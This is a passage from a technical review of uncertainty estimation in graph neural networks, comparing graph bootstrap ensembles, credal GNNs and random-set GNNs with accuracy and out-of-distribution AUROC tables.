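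Poor training cannot explain all of these failures. GPN's average accuracy on the first kind of graph was only 55.5%, which makes its uncertainty hard to interpret. But CUQ-GNN with PageRank layers was 94.0% accurate, and its epistemic uncertainty did not shrink either.

### Ensembles on resampled graphs

An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the same graph, so it doesn't account for how the graph could have turned out differently. Meneghini and colleagues account for this variation with graph bootstrap ensembles, which train members on randomly altered copies of the graph.

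Each copy of the graph keeps the original features and labels, but its edges are drawn at random from estimated probabilities. The estimate for an edge between $i$ and $j$ uses the 20 nodes most similar to each. If 5 of the 20 nodes most similar to $i$ link to $j$, and 3 of the 20 most similar to $j$ link to $i$, the estimated probability is the average of 25% and 15%, or 20%. With 25 copies and four random starts per copy, the ensemble has 100 members.

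As the number of nodes rose from 500 to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty of a bootstrap ensemble of GCNs fell by 94% on both kinds of graph. With APPNP, a network that spreads its predictions by personalised PageRank, it fell by 91% and 92% on the two kinds. With GAT it fell by only 61% and 34%, and on the block graphs it rose over part of that range. The uncertainty of ordinary ten-member ensembles did not fall consistently.

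There are two reasons to be cautious about this success. Meneghini and colleagues found similar nodes in the synthetic graphs by using the hidden positions, which determine both the edges and the class probabilities. A user would not know these positions, and using them may have helped the resampled models learn. On the first kind of graph, APPNP's average accuracy was 94.6% with resampling and 80.8% without, so the two ensembles differ in more than their uncertainty.

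The other concern is whether the ensembles approach the right distribution. Meneghini and colleagues compared them with ensembles trained on fresh graphs from the true process, using a distance scaled by the largest possible difference between two predictions. With GCNs on the first kind of graph, this distance was 0.21 at both 500 and 10,000 nodes, which they considered good agreement. But if both ensembles were converging on the same best prediction, the distance should fall towards zero as the graphs grow. With GAT, it rose from 0.45 to 0.62.

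Nor do bootstrap ensembles detect left-out classes better than simpler models. These are the AUROCs of the epistemic scores, in percent:

| Model | CoraML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| GPN | 83.7 | 76.9 |
| GCN, ordinary ensemble | 81.0 | 73.3 |
| GCN, bootstrap ensemble | 68.3 | 56.8 |
| APPNP, ordinary ensemble | 78.9 | 64.1 |
| APPNP, bootstrap ensemble | 72.6 | 60.0 |
| GAT, ordinary ensemble | 62.1 | 65.7 |
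| GAT, bootstrap ensemble | 62.5 | 65.7 |

The resampled copies may be partly to blame. For real graphs, the method measures similarity by shared neighbours, which works poorly when nodes have few neighbours. Resampling lowered CoraML's edge homophily from 78.9% to 59.5% and broke PubMed, a single connected graph, into about 1,279 pieces. The GCN ensemble's accuracy on ID papers in CoraML fell from 81.6% to 68.7%. However, resampling helped with Gaussian noise, raising the ensemble's epistemic AUROC on CoraML from 54.0% to 98.3%.

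The growth test covers only two families of synthetic graphs, and both are homophilous and dense. They contain about 12% to 14% of all possible edges, compared with 0.18% for CoraML. Many models of sparse graphs are not projective, so the test does not apply to them directly. Standard benchmarks cannot extend the test to other graphs because each contains one fixed graph, with no way to draw a larger one from the same source.

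The growth test also covers only nodes from the training source, so a model could pass it by becoming certain about every node, including OOD ones. A detector's uncertainty should shrink on ID nodes as data accumulates but stay high on OOD nodes. Neither the growth test nor a detection benchmark measures both.

### Credal sets and random sets

Evidential models and ensembles both represent epistemic uncertainty as a distribution over class probabilities. A credal set is simpler in that it contains every set of class probabilities that is plausible under the model, without weighting some as more likely than others.

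The credal GNNs of Tolloso and Bacciu produce a lower and an upper probability for each class. Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any prediction within these limits, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. With two classes, these are the values in bits:

| Probability of the first class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
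| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Complete ignorance now has the highest possible epistemic uncertainty, whereas the entropy decomposition for ensembles gave it only 0.28 bits. But the last two rows show a new oddity, because the interval around 0.5 has almost no epistemic uncertainty even though both intervals have a width of 0.2. This happens because entropy changes little around 0.5.

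To get the limits, the last layer gives each class a range of logits, with a midpoint $m_c$ and a half-width $h_c$. The lower probability of a class combines its own lowest logit with the highest logits of the others:

$$q_c^{\text{low}}=\frac{e^{m_c-h_c}}{e^{m_c-h_c}+\sum_{k\ne c}e^{m_k+h_k}}.$$

The upper probability has the signs swapped. With midpoints of (2, 0), the probability of the first class is between 0.83 and 0.92 when the half-widths are 0.2, and between 0.50 and 0.98 when they are 1.

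The main version, CredalLJ, feeds this layer the node's original features together with the output of every graph layer, so averaging over neighbours cannot erase what was unusual about the node. A simpler version, Credal Final, uses only the last graph layer's output. The table gives AUROC in percent on left-out classes, with the aleatoric score before the epistemic one.

| Graph | Type | Ordinary ensemble | Credal Final | CredalLJ |
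|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | heterophilous | 74.00 / 30.22 | 76.29 / 67.27 | 72.37 / 77.67 |
| Squirrel | heterophilous | 58.32 / 59.13 | 75.02 / 65.85 | 73.89 / 77.04 |
| ArXiv | heterophilous | 58.20 / 65.45 | 64.65 / 65.66 | 65.77 / 63.79 |
| Patents | heterophilous | 48.23 / 60.35 | 68.92 / 69.73 | 70.78 / 60.06 |
| Coauthor | homophilous | 95.30 / 94.81 | 74.80 / 50.74 | 86.58 / 70.88 |
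| Reddit2 | homophilous | 58.84 / 72.09 | 70.57 / 69.35 | 66.35 / 67.31 |

CredalLJ has the highest AUROC on all four heterophilous graphs, but only if we pick the better of its two scores for each graph after seeing the results. A user would have to choose a score in advance. With the epistemic score throughout, CredalLJ beats the ordinary ensemble only on Chameleon and Squirrel. Credal Final's epistemic score beats the ensemble's on all four, though by only 0.2 points on ArXiv. The ensemble is better on the two homophilous graphs.

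The gains seem to depend on the new layer and its training, which is designed to keep predictions reliable when the data shift. Credal sets alone do not explain them. When Tolloso and Bacciu built credal sets from the predictions of an ordinary ensemble, the epistemic AUROC was only 29.54% on Chameleon and 50.97% on ArXiv.

The random-set GNNs of Woodley and colleagues are closely related. A random set gives probability to groups of classes as well as to single classes. For example, a model might give 0.5 to class A, 0.1 to class B and 0.4 to "A or B". The probability of A is then between 0.5 and 0.9, and splitting the 0.4 equally gives 0.7. The probability assigned to larger groups expresses a lack of knowledge. There are 127 possible groups for seven classes and about a trillion for the 40 classes of Arxiv, so a practical model can use only some of them.

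Meneghini and colleagues did not include credal or random-set models in their growth test. Testing these models would be a natural next check, because CredalLJ learns the width of its intervals from a single graph, and nothing in the formulas above makes the intervals narrower when that graph is larger.
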